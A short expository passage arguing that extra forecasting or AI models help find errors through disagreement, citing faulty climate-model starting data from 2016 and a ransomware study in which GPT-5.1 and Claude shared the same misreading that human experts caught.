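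Additional models can also help find mistakes, even when they don't improve the average. In 2016, climate forecasters discovered faulty starting data in two of their models because those models disagreed with the others. An agency could take its main estimate from the best-tested system and compare it with estimates from other systems, investigating any large gap instead of averaging the estimates. The other systems would have to be quite different from the main one. In the ransomware study, GPT-5.1 and Claude misread the payment question in the same way, and Lorenz and Fritz found the error because the models' answers differed from the human experts'.
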